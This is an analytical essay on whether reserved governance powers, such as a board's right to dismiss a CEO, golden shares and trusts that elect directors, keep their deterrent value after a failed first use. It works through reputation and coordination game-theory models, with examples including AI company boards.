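# Reserved Safety Powers After a Failed First Use: Does Their Deterrent Value Survive?

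## What a reserved power is and how its use can fail

A reserved power is a formal right to block, remove or overrule the people who run an organisation or a state, which its holder keeps back for exceptional cases. Constitutions have long contained such rights. In many parliamentary systems the head of state may dismiss a government, and almost never does. Governments wrote similar rights into the companies they privatised from the 1980s onwards, and some AI companies now rely on them as a safeguard, so that somebody other than management can stop a dangerous decision. Four forms are common:

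- A board of directors may dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023.
- A golden share, usually in a government's hands, carries special veto rights out of proportion to its economic value, for example over the sale of the company.
- A trust may elect some or all of a company's directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can.
- An oversight council may issue binding decisions on a defined class of questions, such as which posts a social network must restore.

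The holder is the person or body with the right to use the power. The challenger is whoever gains by acting against the holder's wishes and must guess whether the power would stop them. The resisting group consists of the investors, employees, partners or voters who can defeat a use of the power by refusing to go along with it. A use fails when others reverse it, evade it or get a court to strike it down, or when the holder loses the power as a result.

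A reserved power has most of its effect while nobody is using it. A chief executive who expects board members to object to a plan drops it or brings it to them early, and no dispute appears in the minutes. This effect on behaviour is the power's deterrent value. If a failed use destroys that value, the holder loses far more than one dispute, because later challengers will act more freely.

### Formal and actual authority

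Formal authority is the right to decide under a law, charter or contract. Actual authority is the ability to make a decision take effect. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of the gap between them, and calls the second kind "real" authority. In its model, a principal (such as a board) may always overrule an agent (such as a chief executive). Neither knows at the outset which projects are good. The principal finds out with probability E and the agent with probability e, and both probabilities rise with effort. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, she approves what the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse.

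Suppose the board has all the formal authority but learns the facts only 20% of the time, while the chief executive learns them 80% of the time. The board then makes the decision itself in 20% of cases, the chief executive effectively decides in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and in the remaining 16% neither knows enough to act.

Giving a decision more attention can leave the board worse off, because a chief executive who expects to be overruled works less hard on it. The principal's expected payoff, before subtracting her own effort, is E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, where B is the value of her favourite project and α is the average share of that value she gets when the agent's favourite goes ahead. The agent's effort, e, falls as the principal's effort, E, rises. Suppose B = 10 and the chief executive mostly shares the board's aims (α = 0.9). With E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the board gets 7.8. If it raises E to 0.5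 and e drops to 0.4, it gets 6.8. If the chief executive's aims diverge sharply from the board's (α = 0.2), the same change raises the board's payoff from 3.3 to 5.4. However, close control also gives an agent with divergent aims a reason to withhold information that his superior could use to overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement close to a reserved power, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without approval, and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a high cost. Their examples are the impeachment of a president and the removal of managers through a takeover. The high cost of reversal gives the principal an economic reason to reserve the power for large losses. If reversal costs 5, she accepts a loss of 2 but steps in to prevent a loss of 10. They add that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only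 in important matters. Rare use therefore does not by itself show that a power is weak.

Aghion and Tirole's base model uses payoffs under which no decision by the superior ever makes the subordinate want to quit. This leaves out the main limit on reserved powers, since boards and governments use them in exactly the situations where people do want to quit. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) centres on this limit. In its model, the principal cannot carry out the project herself. She can give an order, and if the agent disobeys she can dismiss him and hire somebody else. An agent who has disobeyed and keeps his job will produce nothing of value to her in the next period. A replacement costs s to find and train, and will produce H with probability β, so dismissal pays only if βH is larger than s. If H = 10 and β = 0.5, βH is 5, and she carries out the threat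 when a replacement costs 3. When it costs 7 she doesn't, and an agent who knows this ignores the order.

In a survey of American organisations, Marino and colleagues found that workers have more autonomy where they are costly to replace and have good jobs open to them elsewhere, as the model predicts. This correlation among ordinary employees only suggests what happens when a board confronts a chief executive, but the mechanism carries over fairly directly. If half the engineers will leave with a dismissed chief executive, the cost of replacing the chief executive includes the cost of replacing those engineers.

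*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the opposite assumption, that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority sits only at the top. Marino and colleagues reconcile the two views by type of decision. Unlimited authority fits decisions that need nothing from the subordinate, while disobedience matters for decisions that only the subordinate can implement. The four forms of reserved power differ in the same way. A veto over a merger needs little cooperation once the law recognises it, because the merger doesn't happen. A dismissal needs more, because somebody still has to run the company afterwards, and staff may leave or investors may withhold the next round of money. A court is a different obstacle from reluctant staff or investors, because a judge's refusal can end the holder's right to use the power as well as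 the chance of using it successfully.

### Deterrence as a three-move game

Deterrence means persuading someone that an action isn't in their own interest. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory with nuclear weapons in mind. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described deterrence as the skilful non-use of force and noted that a successful strike by employees may be one that never takes place. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and that belief depends on what the threatener would want to do when the time came to carry it out.

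A small game shows what this requires of a reserved power. The challenger moves first and either acts against the holder's wishes or holds back. If the challenger acts, the holder either uses the power or does nothing. If the holder uses it, the resisting group either accepts the result or resists. For simplicity, resistance always succeeds. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters for each choice.

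| Outcome | Challenger | Holder | Resisting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger acts, holder lets it go | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Holder uses the power, group accepts | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Holder uses the power, group resists | 2 | −5 | −2 |

One solves such a game by starting with the last decision. The group accepts, because accepting gives it −1 and resisting gives it −2. The holder foresees this and uses the power, because using it gives −1 and letting the matter go gives −3. The challenger foresees both choices and holds back, because challenging would give it −4 and holding back gives it 0. The power therefore deters the challenge without being used.

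Suppose a rival company offers every employee a job, so that resisting costs the group nothing (0 instead of −2), and the other numbers stay the same. The group now resists. The holder would get −5 from using the power and −3 from letting the matter go, so it doesn't use the power. The challenger therefore acts and gets 3. The charter is the same in both versions and the record of uses is empty in both, so an observer can learn almost nothing about deterrent value by counting uses. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, since people don't propose what they know will be refused. They suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit, or at whose favour people in the organisation seek.

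No use fails in either version, because everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. A use can fail only if somebody is wrong or unsure. Let p be the probability that the group resists, with the other numbers as in the table. Using the power gives the holder −1 − 4p on average, which is better than −3 only if p is below one half. A challenger who expects a use gets −4 + 6p on average from acting, which is better than 0 only if p is above two thirds. If both have the same estimate of p, the power is never used, because the challenger holds back when p is below one half and the holder does when it is above. An actual use therefore suggests that they disagreed about the group, or that the challenger misjudged the holder. The outcome gives observers some evidence of who was right, and models of reputation start from there.

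Treating the group as one player leaves out its members' need to coordinate. Schelling imagined twenty men held at gunpoint by one robber with six bullets. Together they can overwhelm him, but if they can't find a way to share the risk, nobody goes first and the robber wins. Employees who dislike a board's decision face a milder version of this problem. Suppose each employee loses 1 by accepting the decision, 3 by resisting alone, and nothing by resisting alongside most colleagues. Then "everyone accepts" and "everyone resists" are both stable, and the payoffs alone don't determine which will happen. A dismissal can therefore hold at first and collapse a few days later because the staff have found a way to act together, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

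In the table, the holder prefers using the power (−1, if the group accepts) to letting the matter go (−3), because a dismissal or veto stops the harmful action as well as punishing it. Schelling would call the prospect of such a use a warning. He used the word "threat" only for an act that the threatener would rather not carry out when the time comes. If a fight would leave the holder at −4 even when it wins, the power becomes a threat in Schelling's sense. By the time the holder has to decide, the challenger has already acted despite the threat, and both sides would like a way out. Holders can guard against backing down by staking their reputation in advance, or by handing the decision to an agent whose standing depends on going through with it.

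Deterrence requires people to believe both that the holder of a power will punish a provocation and that it won't punish them otherwise. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, therefore measures the deterrent value of a punishment as the probability that it follows a provocation minus the probability that it comes anyway. If a chief executive expects dismissal with probability 0.8 after hiding a safety problem and 0.1 otherwise, the difference is 0.7. A failed use that lowers the first figure to 0.3 reduces the difference to 0.2. But if the board seems just as likely to dismiss a chief executive who hides nothing, the threat has no deterrent value. A holder that tries to look tough after a failed use can therefore weaken deterrence by making punishment seem likely regardless of conduct.

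### Four causes of failure

*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2020) criticises recent research on states for focusing narrowly on reputation for resolve, at the expense of other kinds of reputation. The same narrow focus would mislead anyone studying boards and councils. The use of a reserved power can fail for at least four reasons, and each should lead an observer to expect something different next time.

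A use can fail through **lack of resolve**, when the holder could have seen it through but wasn't willing to accept the consequences. The holder may not have been bluffing. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came. An observer should expect the same people to give way again if the consequences of standing firm would be similar. That inference is much weaker if the directors or ministers are new, or if standing firm would do the holder little harm.

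**Lack of capacity** means that the holder was willing to use the power but didn't have the legal, financial or human means, such as money for a long lawsuit, a successor ready to take over, or remaining staff to run the company. This is worse news for the institution than a loss of nerve, because new people in the same positions will fail in the same way. But it is easier to repair visibly, since a challenger can check whether the holder now has a budget and its own lawyers. Myerson similarly distinguishes doubts about a state's ability from doubts about its willingness. He argues that a demonstration of force helps most when others doubt the state's ability, and that tying a promise to other valuable relationships helps when they doubt its willingness.

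**Lack of legality.** A court or regulator finds that the holder had no such right or used it outside its terms. Either finding reveals little about the holder's willingness to use the power. If the holder skipped a required vote, it can hold the vote next time, and the challenger should expect that use to stand. If the right itself was unlawful, the challenger no longer has reason to fear it, and holders of similar rights under the same law have reason to doubt that theirs are valid.

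**Others did not accept the judgement as justified.** The holder had the right, the means and the will to act, but the people whose cooperation it needed thought its reasons were bad or never heard them. The management theorist Chester Barnard held that authority comes from the acceptance of subordinates. Newport's *Authority Revisited* lists among his conditions that the subordinate understands the order and sees it as consistent with the organisation's purposes. Challengers should learn from such a failure to keep their conduct defensible in public, but it gives them little reason to think they could survive a plain and well-documented breach.

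Schelling and Myerson give conflicting advice about this last danger. Schelling wants triggers to be as precise as possible, because once a threat has failed, both sides will look for an excuse not to carry it out, and a vague condition gives them one. Myerson replies that no finite list of words captures what the holder cares about, and that a challenger can satisfy the letter of a condition while doing equal harm. He prefers general principles, interpreted by an audience that is neither controlled by the holder nor hostile to it. His advice looks better suited to safety decisions, where the dangerous act may be one that nobody thought to write down. But it requires the audience to hear the holder's reasons, so a board that keeps its reasons secret can't rely on it.

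Lack of resolve and lack of capacity are the hardest causes of failure to tell apart. When a board gives way because most of its staff threaten to leave, it lacked resolve if its decision would have held had it persisted, and capacity if the decision would have failed anyway. Usually nobody finds out, because the board did not persist. Causes also combine. Staff who think a dismissal is unjustified are more willing to leave, their leaving reduces the board's capacity, and directors who expect this lose their resolve.

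### What "permanent" could mean

A claim that one failed use does permanent damage can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The legal right may be gone because a court has annulled it, a legislature has repealed it, or shareholders have used an override clause, which lets others cancel or amend the power. This kind of permanence is the easiest to verify, but even here a legislature or company can sometimes write a replacement right.

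Alternatively, the right may survive while challengers never again fear the same holder. The charter hasn't changed, but they have seen how these directors behave under pressure. A failure of resolve points to this kind of damage, and the obvious remedy is to replace the holder. Myerson suggests that when a nation breaks an important commitment, the first step towards restoring its reputation could be to remove the responsible leader from office. If challengers fear the power again under a new holder, the damage was limited to the previous holder's reputation and ended with their tenure.

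The strongest claim is that every later holder will be disbelieved too. Such disbelief is reasonable only if challengers think the cause of the failure will outlast the people involved, for example because staff will always have somewhere else to go or investors will always be able to cut off the money. A failure caused by lack of capacity supports this claim better than one caused by lack of resolve. So does a rejected judgement, if the resisting group objected to anyone in that office having such a power and not just to the reasons given at the time. A single later holder who used the power against comparable resistance and prevailed would disprove the claim.

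## What one failed use tells the next challenger

A failed use is evidence about the holder's strength, and the next challenger has to decide how much weight to give it. A single retreat proves the holder is weak if strong holders never give way, but it is much weaker evidence if they sometimes lose. Where staff or investors decide the outcome, the failure may matter mainly because it changes what each of them expects the others to do. Game theorists have modeled each of these situations, and their models imply different amounts of remaining deterrent value.

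### The chain-store game

The game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced the chain-store game in 1978. In Trockel's (1986) retelling, a chain has branches in 20 towns, and a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. If a competitor opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Here the chain represents the holder of the power, each competitor represents a challenger, and a price war represents a use of the power.

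In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the holder gets a (more than 1) when a challenger holds back, and the challenger gets b (between 0 and 1) when the holder concedes. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the payoffs from each encounter are as follows.

| Outcome | Challenger | Weak holder | Strong holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Challenger acts, holder concedes | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
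| Challenger acts, holder fights | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

A strong holder would rather fight than concede, so when it says it will fight, it is giving what Schelling calls a warning. The same statement from a weak holder, which would rather concede, is only a threat.

If everyone knows that the holder is weak, the twentieth challenger acts, because the holder has no later challenger to impress and will concede. Fighting the nineteenth would lower the holder's payoff by 1 without deterring the twentieth, so the holder would concede then too. The nineteenth can work this out, so it also acts. The same reasoning applies to every earlier challenger, and the holder concedes 20 times. Selten thought that a sensible chain store would fight early on to scare off the rest, and he called the conflict between that intuition and the logic a paradox.

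Kreps and Wilson resolve it by adding a little doubt. Challengers start out believing the holder is strong with probability p, and they see what happened in every earlier town. A weak holder may now fight to pass for a strong one. In equilibrium, with n challenges left, counting the current one, the challenger holds back if p is greater than bⁿ.

The challenger's payoffs explain the power of n. If the chance of a fight is f, acting is worth b − f on average, so a challenger acts only when f is below b. Because strong holders always fight, a fight raises the belief that the holder is strong from p to p/f, which is more than p/b. With b = 0.5, every fight over a worthwhile challenge at least doubles the belief. A belief that starts at 0.1 can double three times, to 0.8, but not a fourth, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Only a few challenges can therefore be worth making, and they come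 at the end, when a weak holder has little left to protect.

With p = 0.1 and b = 0.5, p lies between b⁴ (about 0.06) and b³ (about 0.13), so a challenger holds back when four or more challenges remain, including its own, and acts when three remain. This means 17 of the 20 challengers stay out, although each thinks it 90% likely that the holder would rather concede. They are right to stay out, because if the first challenger acted, a weak holder that fought would lose 1 and then collect 2 from each of the next 16, a net gain of 31. If it conceded, it would collect nothing from then on.

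The eighteenth challenger acts. A weak holder then fights with probability one third, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, just low enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If the holder fights, challengers raise their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which leaves the nineteenth challenger indifferent between acting and holding back. Even an initial one-in-a-thousand chance that the holder is strong is enough to deter a challenger when ten challenges remain.

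Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find the same pattern when challengers are uncertain about something different. In their model, the holder loses money on every fight, but challengers see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting. Suppose a challenger gets 1 if it acts unopposed, 0 if it meets a fight, and at least 0.75 if it stays away. If challengers at first put the chance that the holder follows the rule at about one in a thousand, a holder that fights every time will face at most four challenges, however many challengers are waiting. If they put it at one in a million, the maximum is nine.

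### Why one concession is enough

In this game a single concession reduces p to zero, because a strong holder never concedes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies p by the chance that a strong holder concedes, then divides by the overall chance of a concession. The chance that a strong holder concedes is zero, so the revised probability that the holder is strong is also zero, whether it was 10% or 99% before.

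The damage also lasts. After a concession, everyone knows that the holder is weak. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability that it is strong from zero, and Kreps and Wilson assume that challengers ignore any later fight. Selten's reasoning then applies again, and all the remaining challengers act. Milgrom and Roberts reach the same result: once their holder has failed to fight, it never fights again, because fighting would cost it money without changing anyone's mind.

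This is the strongest theoretical case for saying that one failure is permanent, and it rests almost entirely on the assumption about strong holders. Kreps and Wilson "plead guilty" to building a model in which a reputation shatters easily. They add that this fragility is part of what makes reputation powerful, since a holder will go to great lengths to protect something it can lose in one move. They also describe an equilibrium in which strong holders do give way. With two challengers, b = 0.5 and p = ⅔, both types of holder concede to the first challenger, and the second learns nothing from that and stays out. They reject this equilibrium because it requires the second challenger to see fighting as a sign of weakness, which is hard to believe about a price war but easier to believe about a safety board. If people expect a competent board to save its power for large dangers, they will see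 using it over something trivial as poor judgement and will learn nothing when the board lets a trivial matter pass.

Reserved powers also fit the chain-store game badly because they are rarely challenged. A weak holder in the game fights early because it expects many more challenges, but a power meant for rare emergencies may face only two in a generation. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often, and the sooner, its owner can use it again. Kreps and Wilson give the cut-off for when a fight is worthwhile. Suppose a fight lowers the holder's payoff by 1 now, and the holder gives the next encounter a weight of r relative to the present one. The most that a fight can gain is then ar/(1 − r), the value of deterring every later challenger. This exceeds 1 only if r is above 1/(1 + a), or one third when a = 2. A director who discounts the future by 10% a year and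 expects a challenge every twelve years gives the next one a weight of 0.28. If weak, that director concedes the first time, and challengers who know this will act whenever p is below b, however many challenges remain, so at p = 0.1 the power deters nobody.

So far each challenger has acted once and left. A chief executive or a parent company may face the same board for years, so it also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson call a challenger strong if it would act even when certain of a fight. They show that when each side doubts the other's strength, the dispute becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give way. In their continuous-time version, with a = 2 and b = 0.5, the sides are evenly matched when the probability that the challenger is strong equals the square root of the probability that the holder is. If the holder is strong with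 probability 0.25, the balance point for the challenger is 0.5. A challenger whose probability is only 0.3 gives way immediately 40% of the time. If it doesn't, the holder raises its estimate of that probability to 0.5 and the fight goes on. A board that eventually backs down has therefore exposed its own weakness and helped to make its opponent look strong.

Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist who chooses the initial doubt cleverly can make a model like theirs produce almost any behaviour, and game theory gives no way to tell which doubt is right. For reserved powers, the model's most questionable assumption is that a fight always works. The chain store can always cut its prices, but a board's dismissal of a chief executive may not hold even if the board refuses to retreat.

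### When a strong holder can also lose

Suppose instead that every use of the power has an uncertain outcome. A strong holder succeeds with probability 0.9 and a weak holder with probability 0.2. "Strong" now means having money, lawyers and a ready successor as well as nerve. Challengers initially believe there is a 0.6 probability that the holder is strong. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

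Before any use, the expected chance that a use would hold is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A strong holder fails 10% of the time and a weak one 80%, so after one failure the probability that the holder is strong is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16.

The chance that the next use would hold drops to 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31, half of what it was.

Whether the failure destroys deterrence depends on what the challenger stands to win and lose. Suppose it gains 1 if the use fails and loses 2 if the use succeeds. If s is the probability of success, the challenger's expected gain from acting is (1 − s) − 2s = 1 − 3s, so it holds back when s is above one third. It therefore holds back before the failure, when s is 0.62, and acts after it, when s is 0.31. If the holder then uses the power again and succeeds, the probability that the holder is strong rises to about 0.46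 and the expected chance of success to 0.52, so the next challenger holds back again.

But small changes in the numbers reverse this result. If the challenger stood to lose 3 instead of 2, it would hold back whenever s was above one quarter, so the power would still deter at 0.31. A better initial reputation also helps. With a starting probability above about 0.65, the power still deters after one failure, even if the challenger stands to lose only 2. No initial reputation could do this in the chain-store game, because strong holders never lose there.

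The odds that the holder is strong start at 1.5 to 1. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, and a success multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A failure therefore outweighs one success but not two.

The size of the multiplier depends on how much more likely a weak holder was than a strong one to fail *in that way*. If a court throws out a dismissal because the board miscounted the notice period, and strong and weak boards make that mistake equally often, the multiplier is 1 and the next challenger's expectations should not change. This is why causes of failure should be separated, and why both sides argue about the cause afterwards, since a holder that can blame a clerical error keeps its deterrent value.

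Deterrence can recover only if the power is used again, and the holder may not be willing to risk that. With the holder's payoffs from the three-move game, using the power makes sense only if it is more likely than not to hold. A holder that shares the outsiders' estimate would have used the power before the failure, when the estimate was 0.62, but won't use it at 0.31. Challengers then act unopposed, and with no further use to change the estimate, the probability that the holder is strong stays at 0.16 indefinitely, although one success would be enough to restore deterrence. A holder that knows it has repaired itself can still take the risk, because it can rate its own chances above the public estimate.

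### Reputations that fade and holders that change

The calculation above treats a holder's strength as fixed, but holders also choose how hard to work at staying strong. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player whose conduct others see only through a noisy signal. The player is either a committed type, which always behaves the same way, or a normal type, which does whatever benefits it most. In their leading example, when others trust the normal type, its payoff for the period is 2 if it behaves as the committed type would and 3 if it cuts corners. An oversight body that pays for outside lawyers and reads every safety report is in roughly this position, because in a quiet year outsiders can hardly tell whether it is still doing either.

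They show that the normal type can't keep a false reputation forever. If everyone were sure that the normal type was behaving well this period, they would attribute a bad signal to bad luck and keep their opinion of it, so it would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium it therefore behaves badly some of the time, and over a long enough period the signals reveal its type. A good reputation speeds this up, because once observers are nearly certain, one more bad signal barely changes their opinion and a lapse does the normal type almost no harm. When others see conduct perfectly, as in the chain-store game, a normal type can keep its reputation permanently, because the first lapse would end it.

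A reserved power can therefore lose deterrent value without any failed use, through years of small signs that its holder has stopped preparing. However, the theorem concerns the very long run. Cripps and colleagues stress that it is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's earlier result that a patient player benefits greatly from a reputation when its payoff is measured from the start of the game. That earlier result is more relevant to an organisation that needs its safety board to be feared for the next five years.

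Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing doubt about the player's type. They point to models by Holmström, Phelan and others in which the type changes at random. Turnover among directors or ministers does this in practice. Suppose new people have a 10% chance of taking over each year, and any new group is strong with probability 0.6. One year after the failure above, with no further use of the power, the probability that the holder is strong has risen from 0.16 to 0.20, and the expected chance of success from 0.31 to 0.34. That is just above one third, so the power deters again. The probability that the holder is strong takes between six and seven years to get halfway back to 0.6. Turnover also weakens good reputations, so after a well-known success under an earlier board, that probability falls back towards 0.6.

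In the chain-store game, a concession proves the present holder weak, so the probability that the office has a strong holder falls to zero. Even then, turnover raises it to 0.06 a year later. But all of this assumes that strength depends on who holds the office. If the office lacks capacity, new directors won't fix that, and outsiders who understand this won't revise their estimate when the directors change.

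### When a revolt succeeds

Neither model so far includes the people who cause a use of the power to fail. The 0.9 and 0.2 stand in for the decisions of staff, investors or partners, each of whom decides partly by guessing what the others will do.

Suppose a board has dismissed a chief executive, and a revolt will reverse the decision if at least a share t of the staff joins. Someone who joins gains 1 if the revolt succeeds and loses L if it fails, while someone who stays out gets 0. If t lies between 0 and 1 and everyone knows it exactly, "everybody joins" and "nobody joins" are both stable, as in the earlier example of employees who dislike a board's decision.

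Economists call this kind of game a global game when each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the facts, in this case t. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain how this small inaccuracy usually leaves only one outcome. An employee who thinks the decision will collapse by itself joins regardless of what colleagues do. An employee with a slightly higher estimate of t realises that some colleagues have estimates that low and will join, which makes joining attractive to this employee too. The same reasoning works downwards from employees who stay out because they think even a unanimous revolt would fail. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and everyone whose estimate of t is below it joins.

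To find the cutoff, consider the employee who is exactly at it. The colleagues who join are those with lower estimates, so this employee needs to know how many there are. An estimate of t gives no clue to whether it is high or low compared with other people's, so every share of joiners from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the share reaches t is therefore 1 − t, and joining is worth

(1 − t) × 1 − t × L.

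This is positive when t is below 1/(1 + L). When private estimates are very accurate, the revolt succeeds if t is below this threshold, and hardly anyone joins if t is above it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, derive the same threshold in different notation for attacks on currencies, banks and governments.

With L = 1, the revolt happens if it needs half the staff or fewer. The employee in the earlier example gains 1 from a successful revolt and loses 2 from a failed one, compared with accepting the decision, so L is 2 and the threshold is one third. If a rival company offers everyone a job and L drops to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.91, and the revolt happens even when it needs nine employees in ten. The people who draft a charter can partly control both of the quantities that matter, t and L.

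At L = 2, staff could reverse the decision if half of them joined, and all of them would be better off if everyone did, but they will not join. A quiet office is therefore poor evidence that people accept a decision. It is also poor evidence of what they will do next month, because near the threshold a small drop in t or L raises participation from almost nobody to almost everybody.

Talking doesn't always solve the problem. Morris and Shin consider players who can share their estimates before choosing. Honest talk can produce the best joint outcome if players benefit from a colleague's joining only when they join too. But an employee who wants the chief executive back, and would prefer others to take the risk, has a reason to sound more confident than the facts justify, so colleagues should discount that encouragement. A signature on a public letter is more convincing because it exposes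 the signer to the loss L.

### Common knowledge of a failure

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A failed use that every employee watched is close to common knowledge. If a board drops a dismissal in a private meeting, the defeat is the same, but even if every employee hears about it separately, none of them can be sure what the others have heard.

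Whether the power still works can depend on this difference. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with a weak holder and two challengers. The first challenger knows that the holder is weak, and the holder thinks there is a 50% chance that the second knows too. Fighting the first challenger reduces the holder's payoff by 0.2, and keeping the second away increases it by 1. An uninformed second challenger will stay away after a fight, because it then thinks the holder is as likely to be strong as weak. Fighting therefore has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with 0 for conceding. The first challenger stays away because it can see that the holder would fight. The deterrent works even when both challengers know that the holder is weak, as long as the holder isn't sure that the second one knows. A public failure removes that uncertainty, so the power no longer deters the first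 challenger.

Public news has a similar effect inside the resisting group. Morris and Shin note that financial markets often seem to overreact when a central banker announces something everyone already knew. They argue that the reaction can be rational, since the announcement shows each trader what the others now believe. Similarly, a failed dismissal shows each staff member that colleagues were willing to act. It may also change the staff's estimate of t, and it may lower L if nobody was punished for joining.

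A rough calculation gives a sense of the size of this last effect. With L still at 2, an employee joins only if the revolt has at least a two-thirds chance of success. Before any failure, the employee at the cutoff thinks every share of joiners from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the threshold for t is one third. Suppose that after watching a revolt succeed, employees expect at least 40% to join next time and think every share from 0.4 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the share reaches t is then (1 − t)/0.6, which is above two thirds if t is below 0.6. The board's next use can now fail even if reversing it takes more than half the staff, although neither the payoffs nor the charter has changed. This calculation assumes the new expectation instead of deriving it, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a number.

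Strong public information can also bring back the two stable outcomes that private estimates had eliminated. In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, a single outcome is guaranteed only if private estimates are accurate enough relative to shared information. If the shared estimate of t has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of private estimates must be about 2.5 points or less. That condition is less likely to hold after a very public failure, when everybody relies on the same news reports. The next use might then succeed or fail depending on which outcome people happen to expect.

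Angeletos and colleagues then let the group attack repeatedly. When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is stronger than some minimum, and another attack may be impossible until people have gathered enough new information. Calm periods, in which no attack can happen, alternate with periods in which one can happen but need not, and public news can cause a switch from one to the other. For a reserved power, this means that a use that holds against a revolt protects the holder for a while afterwards, and does so better than a use that nobody resisted.

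Their game ends when the regime falls, so it doesn't directly address what follows a failed use. The same logic can be applied in reverse, but a revolt that succeeded with 95% of the staff shows only that t, the share needed to make the board give way, was no higher than 0.95. That is little new information, and it leaves open whether 30% would have been enough. The revolt also shows that nearly all the staff were willing to join, which is worrying for the holder of the power only if they would be willing again over a different issue.

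### Whether to hold the power back

The chain-store game fits a failure caused by lack of resolve. In that model, the holder loses nothing by waiting while nobody challenges it, because a quiet period does not change p, the probability that challengers assign to the holder being resolute. The holder loses its reputation for resolve when it lets a real challenge pass. It should therefore fight the first clear challenge, even at a loss, if it expects more of them. A holder that intends to ignore small matters should announce this beforehand, so that nobody takes its inaction for a concession.

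Lack of capacity fits the model with uncertain outcomes, where the advice about waiting is different. A holder with a 0.62 chance of success already deters the challenger in the example. If it uses the power only as a demonstration, it has a 38% chance of losing that deterrence, and success gains it nothing against that challenger. A demonstration is worth considering only if there are bolder challengers, such as one who gains 1 but loses only 0.5. That challenger would act when the holder's chance of success is 0.62 but hold back after one success raises it to 0.81.

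After a failure, the holder in this model has little deterrence left to lose and needs to win a dispute that a weak holder would probably have lost. An easier win may not help. Suppose the holder picks a case that a strong holder would win 95% of the time and a weak one 80%. Winning raises the probability that it is strong only from 0.16 to 0.18, and its expected chance of success in a harder case stays just below one third.

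The coordination model fits failures in which others did not accept the holder's judgement, and failures from lack of capacity when the missing capacity is the staff themselves. In this model, when to use the power depends on t and L on the day and very little on the holder's courage. Waiting makes sense when staff have good offers elsewhere and a few departures would be enough to reverse the decision. It is a mistake if those conditions are getting worse, because a board that waits for a stronger case may find that the same dismissal would now be reversed.

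In all of the models, the holder has the right to use the power, so none fits well when the holder lacks that right. If a court finds that the right never existed, the holder has no power in reserve, and its reputation for resolve is useful only if somebody grants it a new right.

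## What experiments and international crises show about backing down

In the chain-store model, one concession permanently ends a reputation, but in models where strong holders sometimes lose, a reputation can recover. Economists have tested the chain-store reasoning by paying people to play such games, and political scientists have looked for the same effects in nearly two centuries of disputes between states.

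### Lending to a borrower who may default

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game in which one borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender knew what had happened with the earlier ones and granted or refused a loan. A borrower who got a loan either repaid or defaulted. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalysed the data and reported the payoffs for one version. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, −100 from a default and 10 from refusing. An ordinary borrower earned 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 without a loan. The experimenters gave some borrowers payoffs that made them prefer to repay, and told the lenders that the share of such borrowers was 33% in three sessions and 10% in three others.

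The borrower is like the holder of a reserved power. Repaying costs an ordinary borrower 90 today but keeps later loans coming, much as fighting at a loss keeps later challengers away. Defaulting is like conceding, and it should end all lending because in theory only an ordinary borrower ever defaults.

After many repetitions, play roughly matched the theory. Ordinary borrowers repaid early and defaulted more often as the end approached, though they kept repaying for longer than it predicts. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders already believed 17% of ordinary borrowers would act honestly whatever their payoffs. In the 10% sessions, that raises a lender's starting belief that a borrower will act honestly to about 25% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.17). When they ran sessions without any borrowers who preferred to repay, their estimate was again roughly 17%. If this carries over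 to boards, a new board has some deterrent value before it acts, because people suspect that some directors would go through with a dismissal whatever the consequences.

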